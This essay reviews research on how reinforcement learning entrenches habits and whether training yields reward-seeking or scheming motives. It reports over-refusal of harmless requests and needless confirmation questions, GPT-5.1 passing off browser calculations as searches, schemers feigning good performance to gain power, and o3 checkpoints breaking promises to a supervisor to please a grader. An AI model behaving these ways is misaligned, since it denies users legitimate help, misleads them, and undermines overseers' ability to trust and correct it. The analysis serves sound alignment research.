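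Training on the tasks one after the other caused different problems. Llama's average chat score was −0.1 when it learned chat before mathematics (some of the tests allow negative scores) and 31.0 when it learned mathematics first. Even when it learned mathematics first, Qwen scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a version trained only on chat. Cai and colleagues attribute this drop to mathematics training narrowing the range of responses that chat training could select from.

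Gradients can differ without conflicting. When two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so a small step along one leaves the other objective unchanged. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients for a model's reasoning and its tool use were almost at right angles, and argues that a joint update is therefore a compromise that suits neither. But averaging two such gradients halves the progress on each objective without undoing any of it, which is a much milder problem than a conflict.

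### How a strong behaviour starves its rivals

A supervised learner learns from examples its developers chose, while a reinforcement learner learns mostly from the results of its own actions. In reinforcement learning, a behaviour that is already strong therefore also determines what the learner can learn next. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) works out the consequences for a very small problem.

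In a version with the robot, it should go to the post room when someone asks for a parcel and to the kitchen when someone asks for water. It has a separate parameter for each request, plus a shared one that makes it favour the post room whatever the request. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be its chances of choosing correctly for parcels and for water. Write $v_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $v_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. Both numbers are largest at a success rate of one half and shrink to zero at either extreme. If training follows the average policy gradient with very small steps, then

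$$\frac{dJ_2}{dt}=2v_2^2-v_1v_2,$$

and the equation for $J_1$ is the same with the labels swapped. The first term is what practice at fetching water adds. The second is what practice with parcels takes away through the shared parameter.

Suppose the robot chooses correctly for half of the parcel requests and a tenth of the water requests. Then $J_1$ rises at a rate of about 0.10 and $J_2$ falls at about 0.006. The robot gets worse at fetching water even though it earns a reward every time it succeeds. It seldom earns that reward because it seldom goes to the kitchen, and training on parcels keeps making it more likely to go to the post room. Once it has almost mastered parcels, the parcel gradient shrinks and its performance on water requests can improve, but from an even lower level.

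Conflicting gradients alone don't cause this. If someone told the robot the correct room each time, the two gradients would conflict just as much, but $J_2$ would rise from the start. Schaul and colleagues also found that the problem disappeared when the learner chose its actions at random during training, or had no shared parameter. When it had a shared parameter and chose actions using its current policy, with success rates starting at about 10%, improvement almost stopped for a while in a fifth of the runs. With eight tasks, the learner typically mastered the later ones one at a time, and each delay was much longer than the one before.

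These results come from a one-step problem with deterministic rewards. Schaul and colleagues suspect that something similar explains plateaus in some Atari games, but note that many complex tasks show no such plateaus.

#### Successes too rare to reinforce

Language models can face the same shortage. Many developers train them by sampling several responses to each prompt and using the group's average reward as the baseline $b$. If all the responses fail or all succeed, $R-b$ is zero for each one and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With 32 responses, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about an 81% chance of at least one success. If its success rate drops to 0.1%, the chance is about 3%, so training will rarely reinforce the ability even though the model still has it.

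Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, tested whether training for one objective can make successes at another rare. They rewarded two Qwen models for obeying explicit instructions about a response, such as its format. As training went on, the models solved fewer competition mathematics problems, even with 32 attempts at each. They also acquired a habit of starting with the word "Answer" and giving a result before any working. Before training, the two models gave "Answer" average probabilities of 1.9% and 0.4% as the first word. A short response has fewer chances to break a rule about wording or layout, which may explain why the reward favoured this habit.

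Wei and colleagues then made the instruction-trained models start their responses as the original models did, without changing any parameters. Both solved more problems within 32 attempts, so training had not erased their ability, and the new opening was at least partly responsible for the loss. The reverse test was less clear, since making the original models open directly harmed only one of them.

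Wei and colleagues next trained one of the instruction-trained models on mathematics. Before this stage, 65.6% of the problems had no successes in 32 attempts, and 33.6% had a mixture of successes and failures. After 20 steps, the model solved 47.7% of the problems every time, but 50.8% still had no successes, and only 1.6% were mixed. The later training had therefore worked well on about half the problems, but the model had almost nothing left to learn from on the rest. They ran each configuration only once, so another run might stall at a different level.

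Training on mathematics had a related effect on instruction-following. On a standard test, one model's average success rate rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent but could no longer manage some prompts, which the average score alone would not have shown.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit in their arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning greatly improved a model taught only to work backwards, but only on puzzles that suit that method. A model taught only to work forwards made no progress on those puzzles. A model that had learned both methods improved on every type of puzzle.

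### Early experience that outlasts later evidence

A network can fail to learn even when it has the data it needs. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. They let an agent collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on only those, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more data points.

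In a more realistic experiment, an agent that updated its network nine times per step performed poorly. A new network with random parameters, trained on everything that agent had recorded, learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent's experience had contained enough information to learn the task well, but its network had been unable to use it.

Nikishin and colleagues call this tendency to overfit early experience the *primacy bias*. The bias can reinforce itself, because an agent that performs badly then collects worse data. They periodically reset part or all of the network while keeping the recorded experience, which improved the typical scores of three algorithms by roughly 25% to 35%. The agents usually recovered from each reset within a few thousand steps.

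The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers now put less weight on early overfitting as an explanation and more on measurable changes inside the network. Some units stop responding to any input, the parameters grow very large, or the network comes to represent its inputs with too few distinct features. A network that has lost its general ability to change should struggle to learn even an unrelated task, whereas an agent held back only by an old habit should learn that task normally.

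Brown and Young provide better evidence that particular preferences persist, because their agents learned the new goal successfully and still valued features of the old one. Language models may carry over tendencies in the same way. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) studied small models that interpret driving scenes. Fine-tuning them to reason about what would have happened under a different action made them assign lower probabilities to a shared set of reference outputs, and reinforcement learning did not reverse the change. As with the verbal tic, the reward may not have favoured reversing it, so the models had not necessarily become hard to change.

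### Pigs, raccoons and coins

A policy can learn two behaviours well and still produce the wrong one. The agents that kept collecting surplus keys while chests remained unopened are one example. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) contains the best-known animal examples. In it, Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertising displays, described their training failures.

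The Brelands trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and usually fed them after every four or five coins. The pigs learned quickly and worked eagerly at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box rubbed them together instead, dipped them into the box and pulled them out again.

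Pigs root for food, and raccoons rub and wash it. The Brelands concluded that these instinctive routines had displaced the trained response, and called the process *instinctive drift*. Under the covariance rule, rooting should have become rarer because it delayed the food, but it became more common as training continued.

A language model's pretrained tendencies partly resemble these instincts, since in both cases the learner brings existing behaviours to the task and the situation can evoke them. But the coins seem to have triggered rooting because the pigs had come to associate them with food, so the reward itself helped to bring out the unwanted behaviour. A language model doesn't normally encounter its reward.

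Further training should weaken a pretrained tendency that lowers the reward, unless the model almost never produces an alternative. A tendency that doesn't lower the reward is likely to persist. The pigs, however, kept rooting even though they got less food as a result and already knew how to carry the coins properly.

### Using a browser as a calculator

OpenAI found a habit in GPT-5.1 that interfered with honesty. The model sometimes used its web browser to do a calculation and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI called this *calculator hacking* and traced it to a training bug that had rewarded superficial use of web tools. Training had also rewarded the habit of mentioning goblins, but that only added an odd word, whereas calculator hacking could mislead users about where an answer came from, even when the arithmetic was right.

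Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked in several GPT-5 models, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The habit continued in later models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates of 11.0 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, or about one response in 2,800. It doesn't explain the increase. The later models may have inherited the habit through training data, or something in their own training may have rewarded it again.

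Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues estimated its behaviour by having it answer messages that users had sent to GPT-5.2. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute the gap mostly to differences between the simulated and real environments. That would make sense if the habit depends on details of how the browser tool behaves, in which case a test without those details can miss most of the problem.

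### Does training in reasoning weaken obedience?

Many developers have trained models to reason at length about mathematics, rewarding them only for the right answer. But a user may also want the answer in Chinese, in under 500 words or without commas. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a test that adds one to three such instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems.

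A low score doesn't show that reasoning training caused the failures, so Fu and colleagues also trained four models themselves. The clearest decline was in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | All instructions followed | Average mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| The same fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
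| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |

In the other three models, the same kinds of training lowered the share by between 0.5 and 2.1 points, or only two to nine of the 420 problems. All four models had followed few instructions to begin with, so the share had little room to fall. It fell in every model, but the evidence for a large effect comes mostly from one.

Longer reasoning seems to make models less likely to follow instructions. When Fu and colleagues let a small model write up to 8,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, it followed all the instructions 14.3% of the time, compared with 19.1% when the limit was 1,000. Its mathematics accuracy was 39.8% with the long limit and 28.7% with the short one. They suspect that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. When they tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of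 the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, though the share it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A reminder wouldn't have helped if the model had lost the ability to comply, so much of its failure to follow instructions came from interference while it was generating its response.

In later studies, models that reasoned better were not always worse at following instructions. When Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, the share of MathIF problems it solved rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while the share on which it followed the instructions stayed at about 25%. The share on which it did both rose only from 9.4% to 11.8%. In *CIFE* (2025), which tests whether models meet requirements when writing code, reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning. A programmer's requirements are often part of what makes the code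 correct, unlike a ban on commas in the solution to an equation.

Models have more trouble following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked several open models to reason in a particular language, format or length, and fewer than a quarter of the chains of thought complied. A reward based only on the final answer does not encourage compliance, but developers can reward it directly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes detailed checklists, written by experts, that can serve as both tests and rewards. It also cites an earlier test of this kind on which even leading models scored only about 75%.

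### Needless refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many of these contain words such as "kill", "bomb" or "steal". If harmless requests with the same words are rare in the training data, a model can do well in training by refusing any request that contains those words. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

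Paul Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest (2023) from 250 harmless requests that can sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. Llama 2, a Meta model released that year, refused 38% of them outright. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to an excessive reliance on particular words, which here act as a proxy for danger. A model that understands "kill a process" in other conversations has the knowledge to answer, but the word "kill" triggers a refusal when an explanation would be helpful.

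A refusal is harder to classify as a habit or a good decision when the request is ambiguous. A cautious model will turn down some legitimate users, and its developers may accept that. When OpenAI's training in beneficial traits made refusals more common, some of the extra refusals may have been good decisions. One way to identify a habit is to add information that removes the danger and see whether the model still refuses.

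Excessive caution can also take the form of needless questions. Williams and colleagues tracked how often models asked for confirmation they didn't need instead of finishing a task. The rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 to 17.6 in GPT-5.4, while calculator hacking became more common over the same period.

### What happens when training alternates between objectives

Developers often switch between objectives during training, for instance by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. The 2026 post *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that this has three possible outcomes besides the one you might expect, a policy that pursues a weighted average of the objectives. The outcome depends on how easily the policy can tell the training situations apart and how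 much the objectives have in common.

Suppose the robot alternates between two buildings, one with parcels beside red doors and the other with parcels beside blue doors. If it can see the parcels, it can learn *one general strategy* for both buildings, which is to drive to the parcels. Now suppose the parcels are behind the doors, so the robot has to choose a colour. If the buildings have different carpets, it can learn *separate strategies for separate contexts* and use the carpet to choose between them. If the buildings look identical, no fixed rule works in both. The robot may learn to prefer red during one period of training, switch to blue in the next, and then switch back. The post calls this *strategy churn*.

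Separate strategies avoid interference, but they make a policy harder to evaluate. Developers who test the robot on only one carpet won't learn what it does on the other. The same problem arises with the models that gave misaligned answers only when a prompt resembled their insecure-code training.

One reader objected that separate strategies are really one general strategy with branches. The distinction is partly a matter of description, but it still helps to ask which cues select a branch. The same reader also pointed out that the timing of training matters. If the robot trains in the red-door building for a month and then only in the blue-door building, it never needs to know which building it is in, because its latest habit is always right. It has to learn to tell the buildings apart by their carpet only if training returns to the first building or mixes the two.

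Another reader described an experiment in which small networks had to predict numbers from examples, and the set of tasks changed during training. Some networks learned a general method that worked on unseen tasks, while others kept replacing the answers they had memorised. Replacement was more common when the tasks changed slowly. This fits the idea that rapid alternation favours a general solution, but the experiment did not vary how easily the networks could tell the tasks apart. The post itself reports no experiments, so its three categories are best treated as hypotheses about large language models.

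### When a habit is worth keeping

Habits also save effort. A robot that looks down every corridor before choosing a route may spend five seconds on each trip doing so. If driving straight to the red door wastes a minute whenever the parcel is somewhere else, the habit saves time as long as this happens on fewer than one trip in twelve. In general, if checking costs $k$ and a wrong habitual action costs $L$, the habit is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong, $q$, satisfies

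$$qL<k.$$

Answering a simple question directly saves a language model the computation of a long chain of thought. The same habit is harmful on a competition problem, where $q$ is much higher. This trade-off resembles the one between stored values and planning that Daw and colleagues proposed for the brain.

The calculation can change after training. Moving the parcels raises $q$, and putting something dangerous behind a red door raises $L$. For an irreversible action, $L$ may be so large that even a very reliable habit isn't worth the time it saves. It also matters whether an instruction can override the habit. A chatbot that defaults to bullet points does little harm if it stops using them when a user asks for plain prose.

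A habit can also do harm that the formula leaves out. A robot that always goes straight to the red door may be making the quickest choice on every trip in the training corridors, but it will rarely find out what is behind the other doors. If the company later trains it to fetch things from those rooms, the robot will have few successes for the new training to reinforce.

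## Whether many habits give way to one general motive

Developers train a large language model on thousands of tasks, from repairing code to answering medical questions. The model might learn separate habits for each kind of task, or it might acquire one general motive that works in all of them. One such motive is *reward-seeking*, choosing actions because it expects them to score well with whatever grades them. In an unfamiliar situation, a model with many separate habits may behave oddly, while a model with a general motive can find new ways to pursue it.

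### The behavioural selection model

The covariance rule concerns traits of rollouts, such as a verbal tic. Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, applies similar reasoning to *cognitive patterns*, the computations inside a network that affect what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. One way to measure the influence of a pattern $k$ in a situation $s$ is to remove it, for instance by setting some parameters to zero, and see how much the action probabilities change:

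$$I_k(s)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{-k}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the ordinary policy, $\pi_{-k}$ is the policy without the pattern, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If removing the red-door pattern lowers the robot's chance of driving on from 90% to 50%, the pattern's influence in that corridor is about 0.51. In a corridor with no red door, the influence may be zero.

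Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour whatever actions the system expects to bring about a particular result. The result can be as simple as having a closing bracket for every opening one. Mallen uses the term only to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network contains anything like a desire.

Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. Patterns that produce higher reward have more influence after training. To estimate how strongly training will select a motivation, Mallen draws these causes and effects as a diagram and locates the motivation's goal on it. A motivation to write correct code does fairly well, but it misses the reward for passing incorrect tests. A motivation to raise the reward recorded in a log file does well as long as passing tests is the only way to raise it. If the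 agent can edit the file directly, it can raise the recorded number without earning more reward, and training no longer strengthens the motivation.

#### Three motives that fit training

In this model, three kinds of motivation can earn the highest possible reward. *Fitness-seekers* pursue their own selection or something that closely causes it. They include reward-seekers and influence-seekers, which pursue influence after training. If developers offered a high reward for doing something harmful, a reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then retrain it, while an influence-seeker would decline in order to be released.

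*Schemers* pursue a long-term result that depends on their being selected, and earn reward as a means to it. In Mallen's example, a system wants many paperclips to exist in the distant future, so it performs well in training to gain power later. The third kind is an *optimal kludge*, a patchwork of motivations that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour. Each motivation may operate only in certain contexts, and some may be fixed routines with no further aim.

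Three robots with these motivations could deliver the same parcels for different reasons. A fitness-seeker would deliver them because deliveries score well, and a schemer because delivering them keeps it in service long enough to carry out some other plan. A robot with a patchwork of habits would deliver them because it is drawn to red doors in corridors, watering cans in the atrium and the top button in the lift. Mallen expects fitness-seekers to keep following whatever pressures they meet after training, and schemers to try to gain power. The behaviour of the third robot would depend on which habits it had.

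The developers' intended motive is missing from this list because rewards are usually flawed. If ignoring an instruction sometimes earns more reward than following it, training works against a motive to follow instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that would fit training equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting can make the intended motive fit training better, because a model that cheats when asked to is still following instructions.

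#### Prior tendencies

A motive that fits training perfectly may still lose to one that was much more common at the start. Mallen compares selection to the evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which must be combined with a prior. If a patchwork of habits starts 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 100, the patchwork is still ten times as likely at the end. Many current models seem to finish training without using tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

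Mallen uses "prior" for several influences besides pretraining. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many local ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. But local routines need less computation, which favours the patchwork. Some people also expect schemers because there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward. One reader objected that this kind of counting is uninformative without an account of which goals a network is likely to learn. Counting the rules that fit the robot's corridors has the same problem.

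### The case for a patchwork

Alex Turner made the best-known argument for the patchwork in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the update formula, the reward is a number that multiplies a change to the parameters. A policy usually doesn't observe this number, and the formula doesn't require the policy to predict it or aim for it. In Turner's metaphor, reward chisels patterns into the network. In one of Turner's examples, quoted by Mallen, a robot has a rule that starts a grabbing routine when rubbish appears near the centre of its view. If collecting rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that rule, and the robot becomes good at collecting rubbish without any concept of reward.

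Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into *shard theory*, which they also applied to people. It treats an agent's values as a collection of *shards*, each of which influences decisions in the contexts where past rewards strengthened it. Someone might have one shard that activates at the sight of cake and another that activates among friends, and both would affect what the person does at a birthday party. A shard doesn't have to represent the reward that formed it. People can avoid heroin because they know it would be intensely rewarding, since their present values don't include becoming addicted.

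Another argument is that a reinforcement learner partly controls its own training. Patterns that are already strong can keep it away from experiences that would strengthen a competing pattern, even one that would earn more reward. The T-Maze agent's settled route had a similar effect.

Some of the evidence from language models also fits this view. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when the prompt involved a fishing trip but not when it involved a road trip. Mallen cites an Anthropic model that cheated in coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat. A policy that can distinguish its training environments can keep a separate strategy for each, which is one of the outcomes that *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes.

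Turner's argument shows that a policy can earn a high reward without seeking it, but not that it will. The argument is most convincing for systems like the CoinRun agent, which had no way to learn that a training algorithm existed. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, test suites and examiners before its first rollout. It may therefore already be able to think about what the grader will accept, and reward could strengthen that thought like any other.

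### Why varied training might favour a general motive

The argument on the other side depends on how many different environments a model trains in:

1. Reasoning about what the grader rewards helps a model score well in every training environment.
2. When this reasoning succeeds in one environment, the model uses it more, and more skilfully, in the others.
3. A local habit helps only in its own environment and others much like it.
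4. Each additional environment therefore strengthens the general motive but does little for most existing local habits.
5. If training is varied enough, the general motive will come to dominate even if it was rare at first.

Mallen compares this with pretraining, where a model could in principle memorise each text but mostly learns general patterns, because every text contributes to them. A patchwork of habits is also weak whenever training introduces a new environment, because the model has no suitable habit there yet. If it can already work out what would score well, the update strengthens that more general reasoning.

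#### A toy model with three quantities

*Physics of RL* expresses the argument mathematically. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about how to achieve a high reward and those in which it uses a local method. Three quantities determine which kind comes to dominate. The *skill gap* is the difference between the two kinds' success rates. *Learnability* is how fast each kind improves with practice, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. *Transfer* is how much a change in one environment carries over to another. The tendency to reason about reward, the skill of doing so and the local skills can transfer by different amounts.

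In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and spreads before the local method catches up, or if it starts level and improves faster. Both methods can eventually reach a perfect score. Neither then has an advantage, so their proportions stop changing, as happened with the verbal tic.

A stripped-down calculation shows what additional environments do. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that involve reward-seeking, $g$ the skill gap, $n$ the number of similar environments, and $c$ the fraction of a change in one environment that carries over to each of the others. If training follows the average policy gradient and $q$ is small, then

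$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)\approx-g\,\big[1+(n-1)c\big].$$

Suppose reward-seeking begins in one rollout in 1,000, so that $1/q$ is 1,000. It has a skill gap of 0.5 over the local method, which takes 20 units of training to catch up. In one environment, $1/q$ falls by only $0.5\times20=10$, to 990, and reward-seeking remains rare. If half of each change carries over to the other environments, training on about 200 environments would multiply the effect by 100, which is enough for reward-seeking to take over. If reward-seeking began in one rollout in 10,000, it would need about 2,000 environments.

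A tendency that starts out ten times rarer therefore needs about ten times as many environments, so plotting the two quantities on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. The fuller model in *Physics of RL* also produces a roughly straight line. The pattern held in simulations where environments varied in their starting skills, their learnability and their similarity to one another. These simulations still assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than the local skills.

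The result depends heavily on how well local skills transfer between environments. In the simplified version, they don't transfer at all, so the gap lasts for 20 units regardless of the number of environments. If they transferred as well as reward-seeking does, local methods would catch up sooner by the same factor, and the extra environments would make no difference.

#### Variety without extra training

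*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. But in the calculation above, adding environments also increases the total amount of training, which might explain the result equally well.

The stripped-down model suggests that more varied environments can help reward-seeking spread even when the total amount of training stays the same. Suppose training lasts 200 units and reward-seeking starts in one rollout in 100. In a single environment, the local method catches up after 20 units, and reward-seeking reaches only about one rollout in 90. With training divided equally among ten environments, each local method gets a tenth of the practice and needs all 200 units to catch up, but reward-seeking gets practice in every environment and reaches about one rollout in 45.

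Dividing the training among 100 environments gives about one in 50, slightly less than with ten. The gap already lasts throughout training with ten environments, so further division only spreads the practice over more environments, and learning transfers only partly between them. More variety therefore does not always help, and the best amount depends on how much training there is.

### How well the premises hold up

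*Physics of RL* lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It classifies every rollout as either reward-seeking or not, although a chain of thought might mention the grader once and then solve the problem in the usual way. It also treats reward-seeking as a single tendency, but training a model to think about what the tests will check may not make it think more about what will change its parameters. Finally, it adds up the transfer from every environment, even though a model may learn almost nothing new from the hundredth coding exercise of one kind after doing the first ten.

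#### Does reasoning about the grader help?

There is some evidence that many habits give way to one general motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5 in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

The advantage probably varies widely between tasks. A coding agent that correctly guesses what the tests check still has to write the program. *Physics of RL* assumes that local skill doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts at all, but acknowledges that this is probably wrong. If local skill does help, reward-seeking can keep pace as local methods improve, which makes it more likely to win. But its advantage still has to come from something the local method misses, such as a flaw in the tests or an unstated preference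 of the reward model. When the instructions are clear and the grader is sound, reward-seeking may have no advantage.

Reasoning about the grader also takes time. One reader of *Physics of RL* argued that the model should include a penalty for each skill, because a reward-seeker that depends on local skill everywhere might do better by just improving that skill. The toy model explicitly leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which would make the extra time directly lower reward.

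#### Do only general motives transfer?

The claim that local habits stay local is the weakest part of the argument. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread from one personality to the rest of the model, although it was of no use there. Other general patterns also compete with reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments but unrelated to seeking reward. Something like honesty can transfer too, since OpenAI's training on conversations about health made a model behave better in programming tasks.

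Varied training may favour general patterns without favouring reward-seeking in particular, because "do what the user is asking for" is about as general as "do what the grader rewards". The two patterns earn different rewards only in environments where the grader and the user disagree, so the number of those environments may matter more than the total number of environments.

Reward-seeking may itself be limited to some kinds of task. A model can learn to think about graders in coding tasks, where it often sees tests, without doing so in conversation. Højmark and colleagues accept this and treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a particular range of inputs.

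#### Is training varied enough?

Developers may train a model in thousands of environments but use only a few kinds of grader. Mallen points out that a model with a patchwork of motivations could then earn the highest reward with one motivation for each kind of grader, such as passing tests in coding and scoring highly with the reward model in chat. Adding another thousand coding tasks graded by tests wouldn't change this.

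The general motive also has to appear before reward can strengthen it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motivations reward can act on. It defines motivations as the high-level features a model uses to simulate its personas, so a model's usual character could keep some motives out of its rollouts. In the simplified calculation, a tendency that starts in one rollout in a billion would need an implausible number of environments.

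The order of events may also matter. In one of Mallen's examples, a model tries a crude form of cheating early in training, loses reward for it and stops trying to cheat, so it never discovers a subtler form that would have succeeded. Mallen accepts that the behavioural selection model would predict little if most motivations formed through long chains of events like this, because it is based on a single typical episode and leaves out the history.

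Selection continues after training, when developers test a model and decide whether to release it. They could offer a high reward for harmful behaviour, then retrain or discard a model that accepts. Such tests select against a simple reward-seeker, but a schemer that recognises them might pass.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A reward-seeker and a model that pursues the intended objective behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too. The idea resembles the devaluation test.

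The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning* to teach the model about the grader's preferences. This method trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that all treat a false claim as true. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI systems responded, so the model couldn't copy a response. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the researchers avoided this because a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

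Early trials showed that changing one belief was not enough. A model that learned of a grader's preference for a coding style sometimes concluded that users must prefer it too, and could then adopt the style to please the users. The researchers therefore gave each model two conflicting beliefs. In one copy, the grader preferred a certain feature and another party preferred its opposite. In a second copy, they reversed the preferences. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's rollouts and $p_2$ of the second's, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

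$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive result means that the model sided with the grader more than with the other party.

#### Checking the method

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers blame weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new preference least well. That is plausible, but it also means a small positive result isn't a reliable sign of what a model is pursuing.

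They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues say this matches Redwood's impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

#### Four stages of one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The coding features were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested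 them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Preferences between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, or whether longer reasoning gave them more chance to recall the documents, but found neither explanation adequate.

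#### The broken promise

They then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
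|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed its grader rewarded. In one rollout, it recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, considered how the grader would mark the task, made the promise and then broke it. When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

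The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the researchers gave it any documents, so the 87% does not show that learning the grader rewarded completion had much effect. Most of the difference between the two sets of documents came from teaching it the opposite belief. The late checkpoint may already have assumed that graders reward completion, which would be a reasonable conclusion from its training. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much less common, probably because both mentioned honesty so often.

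In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the late checkpoint again depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early one did.

#### A general motive or one more habit?

These results are good evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking in these situations. They also count against the strongest form of the patchwork view, in which a policy never represents what its grader rewards. But they don't show that a single motive had replaced o3's habits. A patchwork could include a drive to satisfy graders that operates mainly in tasks involving code, and every test of the coding features used such tasks.

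A participant in the discussion of *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* describes o3 as wanting, roughly, to solve the task at hand in certain coding contexts, and thinks it would not tamper with its reward mechanism if it could. The participant still expects further reinforcement learning of this kind to make capable systems at least partly fitness-seeking, with similar dangers.

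The measurement also does not distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the same research project, asks whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align. It says there is most reason to expect this when the model seeks approval to achieve another aim later.

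Following one training run also does not test the prediction about variety, because the later checkpoints had received more training and were more capable. Nobody trained a matching o3 on fewer kinds of environment.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

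The two studies are compatible if reward-seeking requires more ability than Olmo has or more training than it received. OpenAI built o3 as a leading commercial reasoning model, while the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is fairly small. A weaker model may represent its grader less clearly, or be worse at using the grader's known preferences to raise its score. In the terms of *Physics of RL*, its skill gap would be small.

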